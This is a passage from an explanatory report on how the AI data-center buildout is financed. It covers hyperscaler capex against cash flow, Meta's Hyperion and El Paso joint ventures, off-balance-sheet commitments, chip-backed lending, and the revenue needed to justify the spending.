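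The fiber was still in the ground, and other companies got it cheaply. ST Telemedia of Singapore bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost. Google and other internet companies bought or leased unused fiber, which later carried streaming video and cloud services.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The telecom bust shows that rapid growth in AI use would not make the investment safe. Internet traffic kept doubling, but companies that built the network went bankrupt because they had built and borrowed for much faster growth. AI companies will have the same problem if their revenue grows quickly but more slowly than their plans assume.

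Both busts also show that a technology can transform the economy while its first investors lose their money. Customers got cheap freight and data partly because too many companies had built railroads and networks. AI could likewise become very useful even if the investors who paid for the first data centers lose heavily.

The size of a boom doesn't by itself cause a bust. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh traces the financial stress after past booms to rising debt combined with disappointing demand or tighter credit. The federal government paid about 90 percent of the cost of the interstate highways, mostly from fuel taxes, so no company had to repay construction loans from tolls. Railroads had private debt, but they also had public help. The government gave the transcontinental lines land and long-term loans, according to another Brookings article, on OpenAI's suggestion of federal support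 for AI infrastructure.

Another difference is that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have large profits from other businesses and could survive a bad investment in data centers, whereas WorldCom and the Northern Pacific depended almost entirely on the networks they were building. Neoclouds and some developers don't have those other profits, so they look more like the failed telecom companies.

Because chips are short-lived, a bust is less likely to leave cheap, useful equipment for the next generation. Fiber could sit unused for five years and work as well as before, but a GPU idle that long would be nearly worthless. A surplus of chips would also disappear faster, though. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a sixth of them retire each year, so a stock one-third too large would shrink to the right size in about 18 months if owners stopped buying. A surplus of buildings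 would last much longer, and outside lenders have put most of their money into the buildings and their power supply.

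## Have the big cloud companies outspent their own cash flow?

The big cloud companies as a group are likely to outspend their cash flow in 2026, although Microsoft still takes in more cash than it spends. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five hyperscalers' combined capex grew by about a third each year, from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects that it will double in 2026, which would take it above their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

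ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026), from the technology blog of an engineers' society, gives the 2026 projection more precisely, with capex at $800.5 billion and operating cash flow at $707.1 billion. Capex would be 113 percent of operating cash flow, leaving the five companies $93 billion short.

Their latest spending plans support the first of those numbers. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Oracle plans $90 billion to $95 billion for its financial year ending in May 2027. The total is roughly $820 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

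### The latest results

Amazon (2026) reported the largest shortfall. Its operating cash flow grew 29 percent in the 12 months to September, but its capex grew much faster, and free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and Meta's turned negative too (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The Oracle figures below come from *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

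Where a company's results give only two of the three cash figures, the third follows by subtraction. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as % of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125 |
| Alphabet | 12 months to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 89 |
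| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121 |
| Meta | Quarter to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106 |
| Oracle | Quarter to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123 |
| **All five, projected** | **2026** | **707.1** | **800.5** | **−93.4** | **113** |

Microsoft is missing because its headline capex of $45.2 billion for the quarter includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. The company doesn't pay for those assets up front, so the total can't be compared directly with its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow was still positive, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects it to stay positive through June 2027, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

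A single quarter's ratio of capex to operating cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's was 121 percent for the quarter but 89 percent for the year, and much of the difference came from the timing of payments. Rijo calculates that changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with the same quarter of 2025. Without that reduction, the ratio would have been about 81 percent.

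But some of the swing could last. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, and the company has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. If it is stocking up for those sales, the new business will tie up cash for as long as it keeps growing.

Alphabet will probably finish 2026 with negative free cash flow. To meet its spending plan, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operating cash flow that quarter matches the roughly $52 billion of a year earlier, the shortfall for 2026 will be about $15 billion to $25 billion.

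Amazon and Alphabet, the two biggest spenders, together spent 107 percent of their operating cash flow on capex in the 12 months to September. This supports Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that spending has overtaken cash flow, but the combined shortfall for 2026 could be smaller than $93 billion.

### What it means to pass 100 percent

A ratio above 100 percent means that the business no longer generates enough cash to pay for its own expansion. Any other use of cash, such as paying dividends or retiring old debt, has to come from savings or new money. The company can still be profitable and able to pay its bills. Amazon had the highest operating margin in its history in the same quarter.

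Amazon is profitable enough to afford new borrowing. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, borrowing $42.4 billion would cost about $2.1 billion a year, and Amazon's operating income was $28.1 billion in the third quarter. If it ran the same shortfall every year for five years, the yearly interest on the resulting $212 billion of debt would still be less than a tenth of its operating income at its current annual rate.

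Amazon could also spend less. Cutting capex by about a fifth would have brought its free cash flow back to zero. But the cut would make it harder for Amazon's cloud business to fill its $578 billion of outstanding orders, many of which presumably need new data centers.

These companies' shortfall could keep growing. Amazon expects capex to rise "significantly" in 2027, according to 鲍's Chinese account of its earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that the company can afford the program and that cloud revenue will grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Operating cash flow should rise quickly if he is right about revenue, but slower growth would mean Amazon had borrowed for capacity that earns less than it planned.

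Reported profits also don't yet reflect most of the spending. Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, and its capex was six times that. Depreciation will keep rising as the new equipment goes into service, even if Alphabet stops increasing its capex. Microsoft will see the effect sooner than most because about three-quarters of its capex now goes to short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from one-half a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Those assets can start earning quickly, but Microsoft will have to replace them sooner.

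Investors have started to react. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading when it published its results. Weak growth in search advertising was part of the reason. The technology analyst Luke Lango argued that Alphabet's problem was paying for the buildout, not a lack of demand. Cloud revenue doubled, which supports his view, but some of the biggest customers for AI computing, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pay partly with investors' money.

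### Why Oracle is different

Oracle's ratio of 123 percent is similar to Amazon's, but Oracle is a much smaller company and its capex is far higher relative to its size. In the latest quarter, capex was 38 percent of revenue at Amazon, 40 percent at Alphabet, 49 percent at Microsoft, 54 percent at Meta and 147 percent at Oracle. For the full financial year, Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion, about the same as its planned capex.

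Oracle also has less cash and a lower credit rating than its large cloud rivals, and it owes $125 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). That debt is almost seven times its yearly profit at the latest quarter's rate. If lenders became less willing to lend, Oracle couldn't draw cash from a search engine or an online store, as Alphabet or Amazon could. It has a large business software division, but sales of its traditional software are shrinking.

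Subtraction gives Oracle operating cash flow of $23.1 billion for the quarter, which is odd because its revenue was only $19.3 billion. Customers may have paid far in advance, or Oracle may calculate free cash flow from a smaller capex figure that leaves out equipment paid for by others. In either case, the 123 percent ratio makes Oracle look more self-sufficient than it is.

Oracle's customers pay for part of its expansion. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's Chinese report on Oracle's September earnings call, says that Oracle expects to put no more than $70 billion of net cash into its $90 billion to $95 billion of capex. In the quarter, Oracle also signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that require no extra money from it, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Advance payments reduce Oracle's borrowing, but they are rather like a loan from the customer, because Oracle gets the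 cash now and owes computing power later.

Oracle argues that its orders justify the spending. It has signed contracts for $664 billion of future revenue and expects to collect about half of that within three years, if customers such as OpenAI can pay. It also reported that it renewed or resold all the GPU contracts that expired during the quarter at prices 20 percent higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This is some of the best evidence so far that old chips can still bring in revenue. However, those chips date from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer, and Oracle rented them out during a shortage. The chips it is buying now will reach the same age around 2030, when there will be many more chips that old on the market.

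### How the companies fill the gap

In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling bonds and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares. It bought back no shares that quarter, though it had been doing so a year earlier. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.

Ending buybacks saves cash and selling new shares raises it, both without adding debt, but selling shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Microsoft hasn't had to do either. It paid shareholders $10.2 billion through dividends and buybacks in the same quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Meta is moving money from its loss-making virtual reality division to AI, and plans to create a new class of stock.

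Bonds are the largest source of outside money on the companies' own books. The ComSoc blog cites a projection that the five will issue $220 billion to $250 billion or more of debt in 2026, and a Goldman Sachs forecast of around $400 billion in 2027. Their share of US investment-grade bond sales has reportedly risen from about 2 percent in 2022–2024 to about 9 percent. The blog also cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of 49 percent for all AI-linked bonds, a much wider group that includes bonds from power companies and chip suppliers.

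These numbers are weaker evidence than the companies' results. The blog credits its chart of the projections to Gemini, Google's AI model, and the figures don't fit together well. If $250 billion is 9 percent of the market, the market is about $2.8 trillion. But if all AI-related debt, which the blog puts at up to $570 billion, is 49 percent of the market, the total is about $1.2 trillion. Borrowing has clearly grown, but the exact shares are doubtful.

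Lenders are charging somewhat more as these companies borrow more. According to the same blog, the extra interest that hyperscalers pay on ten-year bonds has risen from 0.4–0.75 percentage points to more than 0.9. Another 0.3 points on $250 billion of new debt would cost $750 million a year, which is minor for five companies of this size. The increase matters more to weaker borrowers competing for the same investors.

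The cloud companies also lease data centers from landlords who raise the money themselves. Most of that spending isn't counted in the cloud companies' capex, so the ratios in the table understate how much of the buildout depends on outside capital.

### From cash flow to debt

*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described this shift at an earlier stage. It said the five companies had historically carried much less debt than other American firms. It described debt as well suited to data centers, because borrowing spreads the cost over the years in which a data center earns money, and said share sales might be too slow and too expensive. Alphabet's $84.8 billion share sale five months later showed that at least one company could raise very large sums that way.

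The bulletin also underestimated how fast spending would grow. It cited forecasts that yearly data center spending in the US would rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years. The hyperscalers' capex is on course to rise by about $400 billion in 2026 alone, although that includes spending abroad and on things other than data centers.

It found that investment funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had quickly grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8 percent of all private credit, and estimated that they could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. These borrowers paid about 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other companies.

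The authors saw a contradiction between lenders treating AI companies as average risks and share prices implying extraordinary profits. They concluded that either the lenders were too relaxed or the shareholders too hopeful. That doesn't quite follow, because a lender receives the same interest however well a company does. A company can have an average chance of default and also a small chance of enormous profits, which would go only to its shareholders. The loans are also weak evidence about the hyperscalers, because the loans averaged $169 million and the category covers big data and cloud companies of all kinds.

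In August 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that more than half of the $2.9 trillion in spending it forecast for 2025–2028 would have to come from sources other than the hyperscalers' own cash flow. On the 2026 projections, the hyperscalers' operating cash flow could still pay for 88 percent of their own capex. Operating cash flow must cover a smaller share of the whole buildout, since developers and neoclouds rely much more on borrowed money.

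Forecasts have risen since then. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, expects technology companies' capex to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. By September 2026, Morgan Stanley itself expected $1.2 trillion of worldwide cloud capex in 2027 alone, according to a headline on the Chinese business news site that published 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

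### The gap in 2027

Capex of $1.2 trillion would far exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow, which would have to grow 70 percent in a year to cover it. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29 percent in the latest 12 months, and Alphabet's grew 13 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

| Growth in operating cash flow, 2027 | Operating cash flow | Shortfall | Capex as % of operating cash flow |
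|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent (Alphabet's recent rate) | $799 billion | $401 billion | 150 |
| 29 percent (Amazon's recent rate) | $912 billion | $288 billion | 132 |

The shortfall would therefore be three to four times the $93 billion projected for 2026. The top of that range is close to Goldman Sachs's forecast for the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2027. Alphabet may account for a large part of the shortfall. Gerut writes that the company's capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. That estimate probably comes from outside Alphabet, since its finance chief has put off giving details until the next results. Alphabet's operating cash flow over the past year would cover 60 percent of that amount.

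According to ComSoc, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects every major hyperscaler to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with improvement only in 2028 or 2029. Microsoft's guidance contradicts this, at least until June 2027. The two forecasts may differ partly because Microsoft's measure excludes assets it acquires through finance leases.

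## How does outside money pay for a data center, and why does the debt not show?

A cloud company that is short of cash can rent a data center that someone else builds. The landlord borrows most of the money, and lenders are willing to lend because a financially strong company has promised to pay the rent. The loan appears in the landlord's accounts instead of the cloud company's. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

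### How Meta sold Hyperion

Meta began building Hyperion alone. In October 2025, it moved the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, took 80 percent of the venture and Meta kept 20 percent (Meta, 2025). 许 says Meta sold 20 percent and kept only 20 percent, so the first figure must be a mistake.

The price of the Blue Owl funds' stake is less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at about $2.5 billion. According to Meta, the funds paid about $7 billion into the venture, which then paid about $3 billion to Meta. If $7 billion bought 80 percent, Meta's 20 percent was worth $1.75 billion. This is consistent with Meta's filing for the first quarter of 2026, which valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025 (Meta 2026).

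The $2.5 billion may instead be the part of Blue Owl's money that it did not borrow. The bonds raised $27.3 billion, so the two sums total $29.8 billion, close to the $30 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh uses as the project's value.

He calls the joint venture Beignet, but according to LongPort's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*, the borrower was Beignet Investor, a holding company that owns part of Blue Owl's stake. Its bonds pay 6.58 percent and mature in 2049. The rating agency S&P graded them A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, and the sale was the largest single investment-grade corporate debt issue in American history. The investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

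Beignet borrowed about $27.3 billion, slightly more than the $27 billion the whole campus is expected to cost. Blue Owl's 80 percent share of that cost is $21.6 billion. Much of the remaining $5.7 billion borrowed will probably pay interest during construction, because interest is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until 2029. The lenders are therefore relying more on Meta's promises than on what the buildings cost.

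### The missing chips

At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, a 2 GW campus like Hyperion should cost $82 billion. The $30 billion figure is lower because it leaves out the computing equipment. Meta says the $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity systems, and lists no servers. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's allowance for a building and its power supply, which is $13 billion per gigawatt, or $26 billion for Hyperion.

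Van Nieuwerburgh explained in his March seminar that the tenant of a data center like this one usually owns the computers. At the prices he used, Meta will have to spend about another $56 billion on equipment for Hyperion. Unless Meta finds outside money for that too, about two-thirds of Hyperion's total cost will still appear in its own capex.

### Short leases and a guarantee

Lenders want a tenant who will stay for as long as the debt lasts, but Meta wanted to be able to leave because it doesn't know how much computing power it will need in the 2030s or what kind of building its chips will require. According to Bisnow, a property news service, leases for large data centers usually run at least ten years, but Meta's first leases at Hyperion last only four.

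Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta has committed to five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. Meta describes a weaker commitment, with one four-year lease on each property and options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The rent for the first four years totals $12.31 billion (about $3.1 billion a year), less than half of what Beignet borrowed.

The residual value guarantee protects the lenders if Meta leaves. The guaranteed minimum value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. Meta pays any shortfall below that minimum only if certain other conditions are met. The guarantee lasts the first 16 years, which include all four dates on which Meta can decline to renew.

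Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the minimum has fallen to $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. Meta pays the $10 billion difference. If Beignet has been making equal yearly payments since 2029, it still owes about $24 billion, so the sale and the guarantee together repay the lenders.

Meta would pay about $12.3 billion in rent to stay another four years, not much more than the $10 billion it would pay to leave, and it could keep using the campus. The guarantee therefore makes a four-year lease work much like a 20-year one. Meta is most likely to leave if AI demand is weak, which is also when the campus would be worth least and Meta would owe the most under the guarantee.

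### Why the promises are not on Meta's balance sheet

Three accounting decisions keep most of Hyperion off Meta's balance sheet.

A company must include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect that entity's results and also has a large share of the gains or losses. Meta judged that the most important decisions at the Hyperion venture are about finding new tenants and selling properties, and that it doesn't control those decisions. It therefore records only its 20 percent stake, not the venture's debt.

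That judgment is open to question because those decisions matter mainly after Meta leaves. Until then, Meta manages the construction, runs the property and is the only tenant. LongPort reports that the accounting firm Ernst & Young warned about leaving the project out of Meta's accounts.

The second decision concerns the leases. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins, so Meta will record nothing for them until 2029. Even then, it will record only the first four years unless it is reasonably certain to renew.

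The third concerns the guarantee. A company records a possible payment as a liability only if the payment is probable. Meta judged that payments under the guarantee were not probable, so it recorded no liability.

In 许's transcript, Van Nieuwerburgh calls the combined result a "probability vacuum". He puts the threshold for recording either promise at 70 percent, although the accounting standards give no exact number. Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing and a 40 percent chance of leaving and having to pay under the guarantee. Neither reaches 70 percent, so Meta records neither cost, though it is certain to face one.

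He slightly overstates the certainty. Meta could also leave when the campus is worth more than the guaranteed minimum, and then it would owe nothing. That might happen if data centers were scarce in 2033 and another company wanted the site. But a shortage would also give Meta a reason to stay, so the exception probably doesn't weaken his argument much.

Meta describes the promises in the notes to its accounts. It also reports the most it could lose on the venture, shown here as of March 2026. The last part is the total minus the others.

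| Part of Meta's maximum loss on Hyperion | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Its stake, the only part on the balance sheet | 2.4 |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 |
| Guarantee, if the campus became worthless | 28.0 |
| Money it has still to put in | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **46.0** |

### What Meta pays to keep the debt away

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that ordinary Meta bonds would have paid at least one percentage point less than Beignet's 6.58 percent, and that the difference adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt. Meta pays this extra interest through higher rent.

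In his seminar he used a gap of 1.2 points, which fits the $5 billion better. If Beignet pays only interest until 2029 and then makes equal yearly payments until 2049, a gap of one point costs about $4.5 billion and a gap of 1.2 points costs about $5.4 billion. He also said that the bonds were trading above face value, so investors would have accepted a lower rate than Meta's venture gave them.

He thinks Meta accepts the cost to protect its share price. Stock investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at an infrastructure company, which needs far more equipment. At the end of 2025, Meta's debt was 25 percent of its capital at book value and only 4 percent at market value. The Beignet bonds would have raised its long-term debt by nearly half, from $58.7 billion to $86 billion.

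The extra $5.4 billion comes to about $2 for each Meta share. If the arrangement keeps the share price more than $2 higher than it would otherwise be, shareholders benefit. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the gain far exceeds the cost, but he doesn't estimate the gain. It would be small if investors read the notes to the accounts and treated the guarantee as debt. S&P's rating suggests that bond investors, at least, see Beignet's debt as nearly as safe as Meta's own.

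The guarantee also lets Meta hand back the buildings and pay only the amount by which their value falls short of the agreed minimum. If Meta had borrowed the money itself through ordinary bonds, it would own most of the campus and bear the whole fall in its value. Being able to hand back the buildings is worth something when the right design for a data center keeps changing, but probably less than it seems, because the minimum starts above the amount of the debt.

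### What 90 percent leverage does

Van Nieuwerburgh puts Hyperion's leverage at 90 percent, with $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets. The remaining $3 billion is the owners' money, so a 10 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe it out. The table, which leaves out the guarantee, compares this with a company that owns the same assets but has borrowed only a quarter of their value, like Meta at book value.

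| Fall in asset value | Assets left, $ billion | Owners' loss at 90% leverage | Lenders' shortfall at 90% leverage | Owners' loss at 25% leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 50% | None | 7% |
| 10% | 27.0 | 100% | None | 13% |
| 20% | 24.0 | 100% | $3 billion | 27% |

A fall in income has a similar effect. According to 许, Hyperion's expected cash income is about 1.15 times what it must pay its lenders. If income fell by 13 percent, nothing would be left for the owners, and any further fall would leave the project unable to pay its lenders in full.

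While Meta remains the tenant, neither kind of fall is likely, because Meta's rent doesn't depend on the market value of the campus. If Meta leaves, the guarantee makes up most of the lost value. Suppose the campus were worth $24 billion when Meta left and the guaranteed minimum were still $28 billion. Meta would pay the $4 billion difference, and the lenders would lose nothing. Hyperion's lenders are much safer than lenders usually are at 90 percent leverage, but they depend on Meta being able to pay. A project with the same leverage, a weaker tenant and no guarantee would be far riskier.

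### The second deal

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that Hyperion might become a template for later deals. Four months later, Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, on nearly the same terms.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80 percent | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Capacity | 2 GW | 1 GW |
| Cost without computing equipment | $27 billion | $14 billion |
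| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guaranteed minimum value at the start | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Meta's first leases | Four years from 2029 | Four years, with the first capacity due in 2028 |
| Longest possible stay | 20 years | 20 years |

In both cases the guaranteed minimum starts slightly above the debt. BlackRock had been a lender at Hyperion and became the main owner at El Paso. Meta also gets cash out of these deals. At El Paso, it contributed land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion and was due to receive about $1 billion back, leaving it with roughly a fifth of the venture.

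### Other ways to use outside money

Most outside financing is simpler than Hyperion's. A developer finds a site, gets a power connection and signs a long lease with a hyperscaler before borrowing to build. Van Nieuwerburgh compares such a lease to a corporate bond, because its value depends mainly on whether the tenant will keep paying.

Private credit funds are now expected to be the largest source of these loans. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025–2028, which Van Nieuwerburgh uses, includes about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securitization and similar products. Together, they would pay for about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend. The other 60 percent would be equity, much of it the hyperscalers' own money. The hyperscalers spend that money mainly on chips, so debt pays for far more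 than 40 percent of the buildings and power equipment.

Bonds have since raised more than Morgan Stanley expected. The Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Such debt made up about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds that companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The 31 percent share is a better guide than the 9 and 49 percent shares on the ComSoc blog, which cover narrower and wider groups of borrowers.

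Securitization is riskier for data centers than for houses. Home mortgage bonds normally combine thousands of loans, so a few defaults do little harm. A bond backed by a data center often depends on one building, one borrower and one tenant. If that tenant stops paying, no other rent makes up for the loss.

A bank that plans to sell a loan to bond investors also has less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader, who argue that banks have begun making data center mortgages in order to sell them. Home lenders did the same before the 2008 financial crisis.

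### Loans secured on chips

Companies can also borrow against the chips themselves, or lease them from an investor who has borrowed to buy them. Airlines have long financed aircraft this way. If an airline stops paying, the lender takes the plane and leases it to another airline. Van Nieuwerburgh considers chips worse collateral than planes because they become obsolete much sooner.

A lender can protect itself by demanding repayment before the chips wear out. Suppose a company borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips, expects them to lose their value evenly over five years, and repays $16 million a year. After three years, it owes $32 million and the chips are worth $40 million. If a better chip has made them worthless by then, the lender has nothing to sell and is still owed $32 million. With a ten-year loan repaid evenly, it would be owed $56 million.

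Oracle rented out four-year-old chips at higher prices, which shows that chips can hold their value during a shortage. But a lender would have to sell seized chips when weak demand was causing borrowers to fail, and many other lenders might be selling at the same time.

In August 2026, Nvidia announced the largest plan of this kind. Nvidia, Goldman Sachs and five investment firms (KKR, Brookfield, Blackstone, BlackRock and Apollo) are creating financing platforms that could raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure companies. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $500 billion spent entirely on computing equipment would equip about 18 GW, roughly a tenth of the capacity he expects by 2032.

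Gul (2026), in *AI's future runs through credit desks*, defends the plan against the charge of circular financing, in which a chip maker lends customers money to buy its chips. Most of the money would come from pension funds, insurers and other outside investors. He argues that the plan would make computing power affordable for companies other than the hyperscalers, and might do for AI what venture capital did for startups.

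Money from outsiders is different from Nvidia lending to its own customers. But Nvidia still profits from every chip sold, while the outside investors bear most of the risk that the chips lose their value too quickly. Those investors would need to judge how long a chip will earn money, and Gul says it is too early to project returns.

### The case for these structures

Long-term debt suits a building that lasts for decades. In 许's transcript, Klein compares the new vehicles to the ones banks used before 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh replies that the earlier vehicles bought long-term mortgages with short-term loans, and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Hyperion's debt lasts until 2049 and its owners repay it gradually out of rent, so they don't need new lenders every few months. This avoids one of the main causes of the 2008 crisis, although a company that borrows only for the construction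 period still needs a new loan when the building is finished.

Outside money also spreads the risk. If Meta, Microsoft or Oracle paid for all its data centers itself, its shareholders would bear the full loss from a fall in AI demand. A pension fund can take a small part of many projects and earn a steady return, and Van Nieuwerburgh agrees that drawing on more investors may improve diversification. The benefit depends on those investors knowing what they own, which is harder when each project has its own leases, guarantees and holding companies.

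Developers have also been less reckless than in many property booms. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's summary of the optimistic case, they build only when they know who will occupy the building, and vacancy rates are at record lows. This protects landlords from opening an empty building, but it doesn't show that tenants will want to renew, which matters more because leases are short.

All of this can be done within the rules. Van Nieuwerburgh says Meta followed them and committed no fraud. He wants fuller disclosure, not an end to the deals.

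### How much the companies have promised

By the middle of 2026, the largest technology companies had signed just over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. That is the Federal Reserve's total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Lichtenberg. The rating agency Moody's counted only the five hyperscalers and also found more than $1 trillion, up from $662 billion in 2025.

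Leases are only part of what the companies have promised. Moody's found that the off-balance-sheet obligations of five US giants had grown to $2.8 trillion, eight times their level three years earlier, according to a Chinese report on the agency's study (杨, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*).

| Promises not on the five hyperscalers' balance sheets | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
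| Leases not yet begun | 662 | More than 1,000 |
| Purchase commitments | 528 | 1,570 |
| Guarantees | 51 | 137 |
| **Total** | **1,241** | **About 2,800** |

The total was $350 billion in 2023. It is now more than three and a half times the five companies' adjusted debt of about $770 billion, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The Federal Reserve's total, which also includes Nvidia and Broadcom, is more than $3 trillion.

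Counting these promises as $3 trillion of hidden debt would overstate what the companies owe. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something useful, such as electricity, cloud services or servers, and Moody's notes that the companies will not pay all of it. The Federal Reserve also counts future payments in full rather than at what they are worth today. For example, $100 a year for 15 years adds up to $1,500 but is worth only about $1,040 today at an interest rate of 5 percent.

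The lease total is also too low in one respect, because it presumably includes only the first four years of Hyperion's rent, or $12.3 billion. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion. A company that signs short leases with guarantees therefore reports smaller lease commitments than one that signs a single long lease, even if both expect to stay for the same time.

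Meta's spending commitments are growing especially fast. Its leases that had not yet begun totaled $182.9 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts. By the end of September they had reached $355.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Its purchase commitments rose from $237.7 billion to $454.5 billion over the same six months. Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026) also gives the $454.5 billion figure.

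About $121 billion of Meta's contract payments fall due in 2027, up from $82 billion as of three months earlier. That is nearly as much as a year's operating cash flow, which would be about $131 billion at the latest quarterly rate of $32.8 billion. However, some of the payments are for cloud services and other running costs, which Meta already subtracts when it calculates operating cash flow.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the debt that lenders have provided to structures like Hyperion at about $1.4 trillion. Adding this to the hyperscalers' promises would often count the same rent twice, once as Meta's lease and again as the income that repays Beignet's bonds. In October, Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said that the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is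 Visible* (2026).

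## How much revenue would the investment need to pay off?

These leases, loans and guarantees all depend on people paying enough for AI. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the US data centers that companies finish by 2032 would have to bring in about $3.7 trillion a year to earn a 10 percent return. Brown puts that at roughly 9 percent of GDP, which implies an economy of about $41 trillion in 2032, up from a little over $31 trillion in 2026.

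OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year at their recent pace. If they had to earn the whole $3.7 trillion, their revenue would have to grow 37-fold in six years, or a little over 80 percent a year. At that rate, it would pass $600 billion after three years and $2 trillion after five, then grow by another $1.7 trillion in the sixth.

The $100 billion starting point is a round number. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) topped $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves about $35 billion of the total for OpenAI, which took in nearly $13 billion in 2025 according to *Financed Like Utilities* (vedanjanam). The exact starting point matters little, since the required growth is 89 percent a year from $80 billion and 75 percent from $130 billion.

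The deadline matters more. According to EconoTimes, the revenue requirement applies once the data centers reach mature operation, so it isn't a forecast of 2032 sales, since a campus that opens that year needs time to fill. To reach $3.7 trillion in 2034 instead, the two firms would need to increase revenue by 57 percent a year, although investors who waited the two extra years would need somewhat more revenue afterward to earn the same return.

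### Where the $3.7 trillion comes from

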